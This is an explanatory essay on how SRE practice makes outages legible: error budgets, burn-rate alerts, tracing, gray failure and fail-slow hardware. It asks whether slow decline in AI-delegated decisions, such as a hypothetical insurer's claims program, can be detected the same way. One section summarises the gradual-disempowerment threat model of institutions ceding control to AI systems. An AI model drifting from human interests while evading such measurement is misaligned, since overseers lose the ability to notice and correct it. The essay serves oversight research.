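# How postmortems and monitoring made software outages legible, and whether slow decline in delegated decisions can be treated the same way

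## What makes a failure legible

When a large online service stops working, its operator can usually state when the trouble began, how many people it affected, what caused it and when it ended. Companies that run software at scale can do this because they have spent roughly two decades developing numerical targets for reliability, automatic measurements from running systems, written reviews after incidents, and public pages where customers can check what is working. Most of these practices belong to site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google and treats running a service as a software problem. Organisations now also hand decisions to AI systems and other automated procedures, and the quality of those decisions can fall while the systems keep running. It is much less clear whether the same methods can expose that kind of failure.

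Microsoft's outage of November 2026 shows how visible a failure can be. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, went down worldwide at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and came back at 16:10 the next day, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). British hospitals cancelled some operations. People in more than 70 countries lost their email, and Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reported that Downdetector, which collects complaints about apps and websites, received 7.8 million.

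Suppose an insurer lets a program decide 10,000 claims a month. The program gets 2% of them wrong at first, and the error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point every month, reaching 4.4% after two years. It answers every claim on time, no customer sees an error message, and the letters it sends to people it wrongly refuses look exactly like correct refusal letters. Over the two years the insurer makes about 3,000 more wrong decisions than it would have made at the original rate, yet nobody can name the day on which the system failed. A complete breakdown lasting one day would have delayed about 330 claims until the next morning.

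### The four parts

A failure is legible when outsiders can see it, date it, measure its size, trace it to a cause and compare it with others. If engineers know about a fault but customers have no way of finding out, the failure is not legible, however good the engineers' charts are. Legibility has four parts, which are detection, attribution to a cause, disclosure and comparison. Different practices provide them, and a failure can easily have some and lack the rest.

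Detection means that somebody notices the failure and can tell when it started and how far it reached. Software operators rely on telemetry (the metrics, logs and traces that a running system emits) and compare it with a target set in advance, called a service-level objective. User complaints also reveal failures, but they come late. Business Today's *Microsoft 365 disruption hits 74 countries; Outlook, Teams and Copilot knocked offline* carried Downdetector's timeline of the November outage. Microsoft at first dated the start to 16:17 UTC, three minutes earlier than in its later account, but complaints about Outlook began to climb only at about 17:25. An hour after that, complaints about five Microsoft services were arriving at 19,650 a minute, against fewer than 15 on an average Thursday, a rise large enough to recognize without statistics.

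Attribution means tracing a failure to its cause. Operators again use telemetry, along with their records of what they changed and when, and write up the result in a postmortem, an account of an incident's impact, timeline, causes and corrective actions. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) relays Microsoft's explanation of one such failure. In July 2026, the company shipped a fix for the gateway servers that pass traffic to its services. The fix contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under heavy load. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they ran mostly on machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect gets worse as cores are added. It caused no trouble for more than three months. Then Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, switched its traffic onto the same gateways while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. As servers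 began to hang, their load shifted to the rest, and in less than two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. Microsoft identified the change, the month it shipped and how it caused the outage, though outsiders have to take most of this account on trust.

Disclosure gets that knowledge out of the company. During an incident, operators usually post which of their services are working on a status page, though Microsoft's went offline for a while in November. Afterwards they publish a report. Microsoft released a preliminary report on 16 November, in its portal for customers' administrators, and then a full one. The full report included a timeline and a list of promised repairs, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, commits to publishing a summary after events with "broad and significant customer impact"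 that meet certain further conditions, and to keeping it available for at least five years, but AWS itself judges what is significant.

Software does worst on comparison, which needs a common measure, because the available measures of outages disagree. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the company's October 2025 outage from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time to 2:20 p.m. the next day, or about fourteen and a half hours. Microsoft's outage lasted much longer, but AWS's drew more complaints, since Gioino describes Microsoft's as Downdetector's largest *since* the AWS one. AWS also divides its event into three periods in which different things broke, so even the length depends on what one counts. Downdetector's tally is the closest thing to a public ranking of outages, but it doesn't identify causes, and no US agency publishes a running count.

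### Slow degradation

The insurance claims above are delegated decisions, meaning decisions that a person or organisation has handed to an AI system or other automated procedure. The procedure may be a large language model or a scoring rule that fits on an index card. The insurer's program underwent slow degradation, a gradual fall in quality during which the system keeps running and raises no error.

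Each month brings about ten more wrong decisions than the month before. But even if the true error rate stayed at 2%, chance would shift the monthly count by about 14 in either direction (the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). Because the monthly increase is smaller than this noise, even a manager who knew the right answer to every claim would see nothing odd when comparing each month with the last. If the manager instead compared this month with the same month a year ago, they would find about 320 errors, up from 200, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

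So someone with the correct answers (the ground truth) and an earlier measurement to compare against (a baseline) can detect the decline. Ordinary telemetry provides neither. It records that the program answered and how quickly, and these are the same for a wrong refusal as for a right one.

Slow decline also makes attribution, reporting and comparison harder. Attribution in software depends heavily on asking what changed just before the trouble began, but a slow decline has no definite start. Over two years the insurer may have updated the program several times and redesigned its claim form, while its customers grew older and repairs became more expensive. Quality can fall even if nobody changes the program, because the claims change. Without a distinct event, nothing prompts anyone to write a report. Comparison with other insurers would require adjusting for their different customers and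 policies, and those insurers may not have measured anything.

Microsoft's defect went unnoticed from July to November, but it differed from slow degradation. On Microsoft's account, it harmed nobody until November, and once it did, everybody knew within hours. In slow degradation, the harm is already under way before anyone notices. A sudden fall in quality can also go unnoticed. A bad update, for example, may make a system's answers worse overnight without triggering an error, though someone who looks can at least find the date it happened.

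### Decline, or bad from the start

A decline also differs from a procedure that was poor from the start. Suppose the insurer's program got 10% of claims wrong in its first month and has done so ever since. Comparing this year with last year would not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires a baseline from outside the program's own history, such as the error rate of the clerks it replaced or of a rival program on the same claims.

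The remedies differ as well. Engineers can often reverse a bad change by going back to the version that worked. If no version ever worked, the insurer has to replace the program or return the decisions to people, and those who bought or approved the program face more of the awkward questions than those who maintain it.

In practice, a decline is easy to confuse with a constant error rate, because organisations may never measure a program's first month. If an auditor finds in year three that 10% of decisions are wrong, the program may have been getting worse since launch, may always have been this bad, or may even have improved. The auditor cannot tell which without an earlier measurement or some way of rechecking old cases.

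### Why the question arises

Failures need to be visible because organisations may not be free to delegate cautiously. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI systems improve, companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to companies willing to cede control. If that is right, prudence alone will not keep delegation at a sensible level, and correction will have to come afterwards, when a firm that delegated too much, or its customers and regulators, see its failures. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow deployment of an AI system while a problem they can understand remains open, and quite likely to allow it when the problem is obscure to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* also warns of a wider problem than bad claims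 handling, in which economies, cultures and states could drift away from human interests while every individual AI system does what its local instructions ask. It concedes that this drift would be hard to measure, partly for want of external reference points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this scenario, which it treats as one of a family of accounts that assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside gradual human disempowerment. Even if those criticisms are right, it still matters whether an insurer is refusing valid claims.

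### Where the practices came from

Ben Treynor Sloss, who coined the term "site reliability engineering", joined Google in 2003 to run a "Production Team" of seven engineers, as he recalls in Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the company's book on the subject. He staffed operations with software engineers because he expected them to refuse to do repetitive work by hand and to write programs to do it instead. In Google's *In Conversation*, an interview, he says he wanted to end the conflict between developers, who want to launch features, and operators, who want nothing to break while they are responsible for it. He had everybody agree on a reliability target beforehand. While the service meets the target, developers can launch what they like. When it falls short, launches stop until it recovers, and operators don't have to argue that the developers were careless.

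The practice of writing up failures comes from the older field of accident investigation. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, another chapter of the book, traces blameless review, which looks for the conditions behind an error and does not punish the person who made it, to healthcare and avionics, "where mistakes can be fatal", but gives no reference for that history. The sources used at Etsy, the online marketplace, are easier to trace. In a 2012 post for the company's engineering blog, which he later republished as Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, John Allspaw named his sources as the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel and the book *Behind Human Error*. Many readers asked how to run such reviews. Etsy (2016) answered with a free guide for the people who lead them, and placed the ideas in the fields of systems safety and human factors.

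By then the practice was spreading quickly. Google had expected its SRE book to interest a modest number of engineers at large companies, and the editors write in Google's *Preface* to the follow-up volume that they were surprised when it became a best-seller in computing. In *Production Problems Are For All! with Ben Treynor Sloss*, Google says its own SRE group has grown to about 4,000 engineers and claims that the rest of the online software industry has adopted the name and the practices. Google has an interest in making that claim, and a company can easily adopt the name. The detailed reports that Amazon and Microsoft issued after their outages are better evidence that the habit took hold. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* page advertises a rewritten second edition of the book that covers the effect of AI on running such systems.

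Google also lists events that commonly call for a postmortem: user-visible downtime or degradation beyond a certain threshold, any data loss, intervention by an on-call engineer, a repair that takes too long, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that someone found the problem manually. The list includes degradation, so postmortems have always covered more than crashes. But a team can apply the degradation criterion only if it has already chosen what to measure and what level is too low, and Google advises teams to set their criteria before an incident occurs.

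## How service-level objectives define a failure

Engineers use two numbers to settle what to measure and what level is too low. A service-level indicator (SLI) is the share of events that went well, and a service-level objective (SLO) is the lowest share the operator will accept over a set period. With these and a few conventions, an operator can calculate how bad a fault must be to justify waking someone.

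### Counting good events

The indicator is a fraction:

SLI = good events / valid events

In an example from O'Reilly's *The Reliability Stack*, 59,982 of a website's 60,000 page loads in a day were good, so the indicator was 99.97%. The indicator counts only valid events, meaning those the service has a duty to handle. Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes availability as the fraction of well-formed requests that succeed, so a malformed request does not affect the figure.

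Some requests are hard to classify as successes or failures. In *What SRE Could Be*, Murphy (2022), who co-edited Google's SRE book, describes a request for an image that doesn't exist. The server correctly replies that it can't find the image. The service worked if a visitor guessed the address but failed if another part of the same site supplied a wrong one, and the server's reply is the same in both cases.

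Operators also have to choose where to measure. Google's *Implementing SLOs* compares several ways of measuring the share of home-page requests that load in under 100 milliseconds. The server's own log misses requests that never reach the server. Automated test browsers catch those but may miss a fault that affects only some users. Code inside the page comes closest to measuring what users experience, but it requires a separate system to collect the results, and that system has to be reliable too. The same goal can therefore produce several different percentages for the same period.

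### Objectives and contracts

An objective adds a target and a period to the indicator, such as 99.9% of valid requests succeeding over any 30 days. Google advises against ever choosing 100%, because changes cause more outages than anything else, so a team that may never fail can never update its software. Customers' own connections would also break now and then anyway. Google's *Embracing Risk* treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum, since effort spent on exceeding it could have gone into new features. Google began taking Chubby, part of its infrastructure, offline on purpose because it had been so dependable that users relied on it too heavily.

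People often confuse an objective with a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract with users that attaches consequences, such as a refund, to a missed target. To tell them apart, Google suggests asking what happens if the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, it is an objective. Google Search, for example, has no SLA with the public. Other services have both. For a typical paid business service, Google might promise customers 99.9% availability each quarter, with penalties, and set a stricter internal objective so that engineers can react before the company owes anyone money. A company can miss an internal objective without customers learning that it existed.

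### The budget, and what happens when it runs out

Once the operator has accepted that some events will fail, the objective fixes how many:

error budget = 1 − SLO

A service with a 99.9% objective has an error budget of 0.1%. In an example from Google, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses up half the budget, so outages can be measured by their errors as well as their duration.

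The error budget changes nothing unless people have agreed in advance what to do when it runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such an agreement for an imaginary mobile game. If the game has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team must halt every release except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its objective. The team must also stop work on new features if its own code was at fault, but not if a company-wide network failure was the cause. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, which is about eight minutes of total outage at a 99.9% target, requires a postmortem with at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes. The freeze is meant to remove the largest source of new errors, not to punish the team, since Thurgood attributes about 70% of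 Google's outages to changes.

Not all teams apply the rule so strictly. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) works through hypothetical cases under another Google policy from the same month. In one, half of all requests fail for an hour, which uses 70% of the monthly budget, and routine errors use up the rest. The engineers know the cause and think a repeat unlikely, so releases continue. Tipton and Bramley defend this as deliberate, because the policy favours development speed. What a team must do after spending its budget therefore depends on the policy its managers signed.

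The measurement period also matters. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* lets the freeze end when the month resets, so an outage on the 30th holds developers up only briefly. Google elsewhere recommends a rolling four-week window, since users still remember an outage after the month ends.

Neither arrangement works well for a very large outage. If Exchange Online had had a 99.9% target over 30 days, and every request had failed during the nearly 24 hours of Microsoft's November outage, the service would have used about 33 months of budget. On a rolling window, though, the outage would stop counting after 30 days, just as a 45-minute outage would. Murphy has seen a team use up its budget for the next twenty years, and writes that nobody understands well how to respond. He would separate budgets from objectives until somebody does.

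### How fast is too fast

Engineers need to learn of a problem before it uses up the error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* evaluates alerting rules by four criteria. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a significant event, meaning one that uses a large part of the budget. Recall is the share of significant events that trigger an alert. Detection time is how long the alert takes to arrive, and reset time is how long it continues after the problem ends.

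Simple alerting rules do well on some measures and badly on others. With a 99.9% target over 30 days, a rule could send an alert whenever at least 0.1% of the last ten minutes' requests failed. A total outage would trigger it in 0.6 seconds. But ten minutes at a 0.1% error rate uses only 0.02% of the monthly error budget, so an engineer could ignore 144 alerts a day and still meet the target. Averaging over 36 hours improves precision but makes reset time much worse, because the alert for a short total outage would stay on for a day and a half. A rule that waits for errors to persist for an hour is even worse, since a total outage would use 140% of the budget before anyone was alerted.

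The rules that Google prefers measure the speed at which a service spends its budget:

burn rate = observed error rate / error budget

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 2 it lasts 15 days. A total outage of a 99.9% service has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes. The share of the budget that a fault spends during any stretch of time is

share spent = burn rate × window / period

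and, turned round, the burn rate that spends a chosen share within a chosen window is

burn rate = share spent × period / window

The period is 30 days, or 720 hours. As a starting point, Google suggests paging an engineer (sending an alarm that demands attention at any hour) if the service spends 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. If it spends 10% in three days, the monitoring system should open a ticket, which can wait for the next working day. The thresholds follow:

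- 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4
- 0.05 × 720 / 6 = 6
- 0.10 × 720 / 72 = 1

Multiplying each burn rate by the error budget of 0.1% gives the error rate that triggers the alert. The full configuration adds another ticket rule with a 24-hour window and pairs every window with a shorter one.

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Error rate at a 99.9% target | Budget spent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
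| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | 2% | page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | 5% | page |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 0.3% | 10% | ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | ticket |

A single alerting rule would leave a large gap. If a team alerted only when the service spent 5% of its monthly error budget in an hour, which takes a burn rate of 36, a fault with a burn rate of 35 would use up the whole budget in under 21 hours without triggering an alert.

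The short window reduces reset time, which is how long an alert keeps sounding after the fault has ended. The alert sounds only while the error rate is above the threshold over both windows. Suppose 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The hourly average crosses 1.44% during the burst and stays above it for most of an hour afterward, so an alert on that average alone would sound that whole time. The five-minute average falls below 1.44% within five minutes of the fault ending, which silences the alert. Google recommends making the short window a twelfth of the long one.

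SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* describes how the music-streaming company adopted the scheme almost unchanged. Google recommends against making an alert wait until its condition has held for a while, but SoundCloud adds a short wait, two minutes for the fastest alert. A service that has just begun to receive traffic has almost no history, so a few early errors would otherwise set off every alert at once. The wait slows detection slightly but improves precision. *How to alert on SLOs*, a hands-on account of setting up such alerts, concludes that nobody can perfect all four criteria without receiving too many alerts, most of which would require no action.

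### Three faults

Consider a service with the 99.9% target, the thresholds in the table and no errors at all before the trouble starts. The time until an alert is

time to alert = (error budget / observed error rate) × window × threshold burn rate

In a total outage every request fails, so the hourly average error rate crosses 1.44% after 1.44% of an hour, or about 52 seconds. The five-minute average has already crossed it. By then the outage has used 2% of the budget, and the engineer has about 42 minutes before the rest is gone. With SoundCloud's extra wait, the page would arrive just under three minutes into the outage.

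Suppose instead that a steady 0.2% of requests fail. This is a burn rate of 2, too slow to trigger any rule except the three-day one. If there were no errors before the fault, the three-day average reaches 0.1% after about 36 hours, when the fault has filled half the window. This triggers a ticket, with 10% of the budget used. The whole budget would last 15 days at this rate, so the team has 13 and a half days left to find the fault. Real services always have some errors, so the alert comes sooner. If 0.05% of requests had been failing all along, which Tipton and Bramley take as normal for their service, the jump to 0.2% would trigger the ticket after 24 hours.

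Finding a fault can take much longer than noticing it. In Tipton and Bramley's hypothetical slow burn, a change raises the error rate to 0.15% and nobody can find the cause. Under their policy, a ticket arrives around day 5 and the developers join on day 7. The first set of repairs reaches users on day 16 and doesn't help, and by then the team has shipped two weeks of daily releases that it can't practically undo. Releases stop on day 20, and executives hear about the problem on day 60.

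Under a 99.9% target, a steady error rate of 0.09% never triggers an alert. The burn rate is 0.9, below every threshold, and the service ends each month with a tenth of its error budget unused. A service with a million requests a day would fail 900 of them daily, for years, while meeting its objective. By that definition nothing has gone wrong, because the operator declared this level of errors acceptable when it chose the target.

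### The target makes the failure

Raising the target to 99.95% halves the budget to 0.05% without changing the service or users' experience of it. The same 0.09% error rate becomes a burn rate of 1.8, which triggers a ticket after 40 hours. The budget runs out in under 17 days, and releases then stop under Thurgood's policy.

Targets do differ like this within a single company. SoundCloud allows its internal service api-v4 an error rate of 0.1% and another, api-v3, 0.2%. If both began to fail 0.15% of requests, the monitoring system would open a ticket for api-v4 after two days and do nothing about api-v3. There may be good reasons for the difference, but someone counting SoundCloud's failures from its alerts would miss the one in api-v3, even though it affected users too.

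An operator that sets a service-level objective decides what its alerts will report as a failure. A total outage breaches almost any reasonable target, but whether a partial or slow degradation counts as a failure depends on the target chosen.

The objective also doesn't depend on how good the service used to be. Errors could rise from 0.02% to 0.09% over two years without triggering an alert. A trend report would show the rise, and Google describes one that compares each indicator with the previous quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. But somebody has to read the report and decide that a service still meeting its target deserves attention.

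Setting an objective from current performance can also make poor service the standard. In a worked example from Google, the servers behind an imaginary game answered 97.123% of requests successfully over four weeks, so the proposed objective is 97%, which permits 109,897 failures in four weeks of similar traffic. The servers failed nearly 29 times as many requests as a 99.9% objective would have allowed. Google presents the 97% objective only as a first draft to improve on. Google's earlier book advises against copying current performance because it may commit a team to a needlessly strict target, but if a service was bad from the start, the target may be too lenient.

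Customers don't take part in setting the objective. Google wants agreement from the product managers, the developers and the team that runs the service, all of whom work for the operator. It also lets a team that is having trouble launching features loosen the objective. Users influence it mainly by complaining. O'Reilly infers that 99.97% is good enough because nobody complained that day. Google's procedure is better. It plots support tickets against error budget used and looks into the days that don't fit, such as one with 40 tickets and no budget loss, and another with 5 tickets and a 10% loss. The method depends on customers being able to tell that something went wrong, as they can when a page won't load. Someone who receives a plausible but mistaken refusal letter from an insurer may never complain.

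### Answers that arrive

For the game, Google counts a request as failed if the server returns an error code in the 500s, meaning the server itself broke, and counts every other reply as a success. SoundCloud uses the same rule for its alerts. Under this rule, a wrong answer that is prompt and well formed counts as a success. An insurer that applied the rule to its claims program would have recorded perfect service during the two years when the program made 3,000 additional wrong decisions.

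Google writes that correctness matters for every system but that meeting a correctness target is "usually not an SRE responsibility", because correctness tends to depend on the data rather than the infrastructure. For the game's league tables, Google proposes a correctness indicator. Engineers plant records for which they already know the right output and count how often the program produces it, or they recompute a sample of real records by a separate method that usually takes more resources. Both approaches work because a player's correct score can be calculated. An error budget for decisions would need someone to establish which refusals were right, and no formula does that for an insurance claim.

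The fraction also requires every event to be counted as either good or bad, and it isn't obvious how to count a reply that is slightly less helpful than last year's. Murphy thinks the model works poorly where success is a matter of degree. Desai (2020), in *When SLOs Attack*, similarly warns that objectives rest on an unstated model of how services behave, and that its simplifying assumptions don't always hold.

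A service-level objective also counts all bad events equally. Google contrasts a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The error counts could match, but Google would take the whole service down to stop the leak. Murphy objects that operators have no good way to distinguish one outage of 100 minutes from 100 outages of a minute each. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, write that products now face losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and data loss, and that these call for "error budgets of zero". This is a notable concession because Treynor Sloss gave the discipline its name. A burn rate divides by the budget, so it can't be calculated when the budget is zero, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss turn to methods for anticipating hazards before anything fails.

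### Quiet services and loose targets

The standard thresholds work poorly for services with little traffic. Google gives the example of a service that receives ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% target. One failed request raises the hourly error rate to 10%, a burn rate of 100 (Google's text has 1,000, apparently a slip), and pages an engineer immediately. That one failure also uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget, which allows only seven failures in 30 days. The insurer's 10,000 claims a month come to about 14 an hour, not much more than in Google's example.

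The remedies for low traffic have drawbacks. Engineers can add artificial requests, but if a fault affects only real users, the successful artificial requests will hide it. They can pool several small services into one indicator, but then a complete failure of one service may not show up. They can also have the software retry failed requests automatically, or lower the target, though lowering the target is a product decision that affects more than the alerts.

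A loose target can make an alert impossible to trigger. With a 90% objective, a total outage uses only 1.4% of the monthly error budget in an hour, so an alert that requires 2% in an hour can never fire. *How to alert on SLOs* describes a test on a small service with a 95% objective over 28 days, where the one-hour alert would fire only if at least 67.2% of requests failed. At 99.999%, a total outage uses the whole month's budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected a single measurement. Google acknowledges that no alert can protect such a target. Engineers have to design the service so that total outages hardly ever happen, for instance by releasing each change to 1% of users first. A change that fails completely for those users would take 43 minutes to use up the budget.

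An alert gives the engineer an error rate and a time, but little else. In *Observability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda (2026) complain that alerts built on simple metrics offer no guidance on fixing the underlying fault, and they prefer objectives built on detailed records of individual events. Majors co-founded a company that sells tools for keeping such records, but the complaint is fair, because a burn rate of 14.4 can come from a bad release, a failed disk or somebody else's network.

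## Tracing a failure to its cause, and the failures that monitoring misses

In a large service, each request may pass through a dozen programs on different machines, so an engineer who receives an alert still has to find out which program is at fault. The three main kinds of telemetry (metrics, logs and traces) each help in a different way.

### One failed request

Suppose a customer of the insurer uploads photos of a damaged car, waits ten seconds and gets an error page. Her request reached a web server, which called a claims service. The claims service called a policy service to check that she was covered, and the policy service queried a database.

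A metric is a number that a system records at regular intervals, such as the share of uploads that failed each minute. Here that share jumped from 0.1% to 4% at 14:05. Metrics are only totals, so they take little storage, but this customer's upload appears in them as one failure among many.

A log is a series of time-stamped entries that a program writes as it works. The web server's log has an entry at 14:07:32 for a call to the claims service that got no reply within ten seconds. The claims service's log has similar entries for calls to the policy service. But because each program keeps its own log, it is hard to tell which entries concern the same customer when hundreds of customers are uploading at once.

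Traces solve this problem. The web server gives each request an identifying number, and every program passes that number along with its calls. Each program reports the number, when it started and finished, and which program called it. Engineers call this report a span, and the spans for one request form a tree. In this customer's trace, the database answered every query within 3 milliseconds, but the policy service sent it about 3,300 queries, one after another, before the web server stopped waiting, while a normal upload needs only one. The spans also record each program's version, and the policy service was running one released at 14:00.

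Google engineers described this method in a 2010 paper on Dapper, the company's internal tracing system. They built the tracing into a few libraries that nearly all of Google's programs already used for communication, so most programmers didn't have to add anything. To limit overhead, the first production version recorded about one request in 1,024. That is plenty to diagnose a fault that affects 4% of millions of requests. At the insurer, which handles 10,000 claims a month, the same rate would capture about ten a month, and about three of the 3,000 additional wrong decisions made over two years.

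Companies that don't want to build their own system can use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project formed in 2019 from two earlier ones. It standardises the format of metrics, logs and traces, so that programs from different suppliers can contribute to the same trace. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to details like the model that handled a request, the amount of text in the input and output, and the reason the model stopped generating text. If the insurer's program were a language model, these records would help an engineer find out why it was slow or expensive, but not whether it was right to refuse a claim.

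### What observability means

Engineers often call this whole practice observability, a term from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kálmán asked when someone who sees only a system's outputs can work out its internal state. In a simple version, the system moves in steps:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is the hidden state, a list of n numbers, and y is the instrument readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes, and C describes which parts of it the instruments measure. The system is observable if the matrix made by stacking C, CA, CA², up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, which means the readings contain n independent pieces of information about the state.

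The state of a car moving at a steady speed is its position and its speed. If the instrument measures position, two readings also give the speed, so the car is observable. If the only instrument is a speedometer, no number of readings is enough to locate the car, because cars in different places moving at the same speed produce identical readings.

Nobody has equations like these for a large website, and software engineers turned Kálmán's yes-or-no property into a matter of degree. The blog post *Paper Review* (2025) gives a typical definition of observability as how well someone can understand a system's internal state from the signals it produces. This looser definition is useful, but it leaves out Kálmán's finding that some states stay hidden however long anyone watches. The insurer's telemetry is like the speedometer, and collecting more of the same measurements won't expose the bad decisions.

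### Why a recent change is easy to catch

Engineers can often find a failure's cause without studying individual requests. Changes are the usual cause, so an engineer who sees errors jump at 14:05 first checks the record of changes released in the preceding minutes.

Many operators also use canary releases, in which they release a change to a small group first, perhaps 1% of users, and compare it with the old version that everyone else is still using. Both groups use the service at the same time, so a busy afternoon affects both, and a difference between them points to the new version. If the new version does worse, the operator rolls it back, returning everyone to the old one. If the errors then stop, the engineers have further evidence that the change caused them, and users have a working service before anyone understands the fault.

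Each of these steps gives engineers a baseline. The record of changes lets them compare the system before and after a change, the canary release lets them compare the two versions side by side, and the rollback restores the old version so they can see whether the problem disappears. When a system degrades slowly, engineers often have none of these baselines.

Even with a baseline, a canary release can miss small differences. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and sends 10,000 of them to the new version. If the old version fails 0.1% of requests, the engineers expect about 10 failures in the canary group, give or take 3. A new version that fails twice as often produces about 20, which they would probably notice. A version that fails 0.11% of the time produces about 11, which they can't distinguish from chance. The team accepts it, and it becomes the old version in the next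 comparison. Ten releases that each add 0.01 percentage points would double the error rate, even though each passed its test. To see the rise, the team would have to compare the latest version with one from ten releases ago, which it has probably stopped running.

Some faults also appear only under conditions that a canary release doesn't create. Microsoft's gateway defect did no harm until heavy traffic arrived months later. Engineers can only compare what they measure, so a version that gives worse answers at the same speed will pass if they don't measure answer quality. Some of the faults that worsened AI models' answers in 2025 got through canary releases.

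### Gray failure

Customers sometimes suffer from faults that the operator's checks don't detect. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, studied such faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In their model, an observer checks the health of a system used by apps, which can be programs or people. Gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. If both detect the problem, as in a crash, the operator soon repairs it. If only the observer detects it, the operator can fix the fault before it hurts anyone.

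Some of their cases involved virtual machines, which are simulated computers that customers rent and that share physical hardware. A bug could cut a virtual machine off from the network while it kept running. Azure's management program relied on a heartbeat, a regular signal that a machine is still running. The signal traveled through the physical computer hosting the virtual machine, not over the broken connection, so the program kept recording the machine as healthy. In one incident that Huang and colleagues chart, a machine's network traffic collapsed shortly after Azure moved it to other hardware. The program recorded it as down only when the customer rebooted it, and Azure found the underlying fault well after the charted period ended. Traffic counters inside the machine had shown the collapse from the start, but the health check didn't use them.

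Spare equipment, which protects against crashes, can make gray failure worse. If a network switch stops, traffic goes around it. If it silently drops some of the data, the routing software keeps using it. Suppose a request needs answers from m servers and reaches each of them through one of n switches chosen at random. The chance that it passes through one particular switch is

1 − ((n − 1) / n)ᵐ

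With 100 servers and 16 switches, this comes to 99.8%, so one faulty switch delays nearly every request. Adding switches barely lowers that figure at this scale, and it makes a gray failure more likely. If each switch has a 1% chance of a gray failure, the chance that at least one has it is 3.9% with 4 switches and 14.9% with 16.

Gray failures often grow into ordinary ones. In another Azure case, a storage server was running out of room, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that decided where to store data. The program kept sending data to the server, which kept crashing and restarting until Azure took it out of service. That left less room on the other servers, and the same failure spread through the system. Virtual machines had begun to record more storage errors before the storage side detected anything, so Azure already had evidence that could have given it time to act. Ordinary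 checks eventually detected the failure too, but they never detect the insurer's wrong refusals, because those don't make its program crash.

Huang and colleagues recommend checking a service from the user's side. For example, Microsoft's Pingmesh system has servers send each other test messages and measures the delays an application would experience. Such tests add load to a system that may already be performing poorly, and they can't reproduce everything customers do. Huang and colleagues therefore also recommend combining observations from many components, since a fault may be invisible from any single one. Huang later presented Panorama, which analyses a program's code so that any component can report on the others it interacts with.

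The 2017 paper attributes most cloud incidents to gray failure, based on engineers' experience at one company. It gives no count and no average time to detection.

### Hardware that slows down

Better figures on detection time exist for hardware that keeps working far below its normal speed. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collected 101 reports of such faults from 12 institutions, with clusters of between 100 and more than 10,000 machines. In one case, a network card slowed to a millionth of its normal speed. Jobs that depended on it kept their places in the queue, which soon slowed down a cluster of 100 machines. At another institution, some disks ran at a thousandth of the speed engineers had measured in an office, because faulty fans were shaking the racks.

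It took minutes to identify the faulty hardware in 1% of cases, hours in 13%, days in 13%, weeks in 11% and months in 17%. The time is unknown for the other 45%. About half of the cases with a known time took weeks or longer, though somebody may have noticed much earlier that things were slow. The figures come from engineers' memories of incidents bad enough to remember, so they probably overstate how long a typical case takes.

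Several of these faults were hard to find because they were not in the part that slowed down. In one data centre, some machines slowed down whenever others in the same rack drew too much power, and the diagnosis took months. A vendor tried for months to reproduce a slowdown at its sea-level laboratory but couldn't, because the hardware overheated only at high altitude. At another institution, operators added machines to a database that had fallen behind on its work, and it got slower. It took a month to find that faulty start-up software was running the new machines' processors below their proper speed, while each new machine still received a full share of the work.

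Error correction can also hide the decline of some hardware. When a disk or memory chip makes an occasional error, its built-in software corrects the error or tries again without reporting it. As errors become more frequent, the corrections take more time, until the part is hardly usable even though it reports no errors. Gunawi and colleagues want vendors to send an explicit warning when corrections become much more common than expected.

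One group of researchers had hoped to calculate how often hardware slows down, but couldn't because many institutions didn't record hardware speed and others didn't have permission to share their data. One large institution gave them its repair tickets, but its engineers had no standard term for the problem, and a search for "slow" returned hundreds of tickets about other things. *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems* (Dong, Hua and colleagues, 2025) still describes the problem as common and severe.

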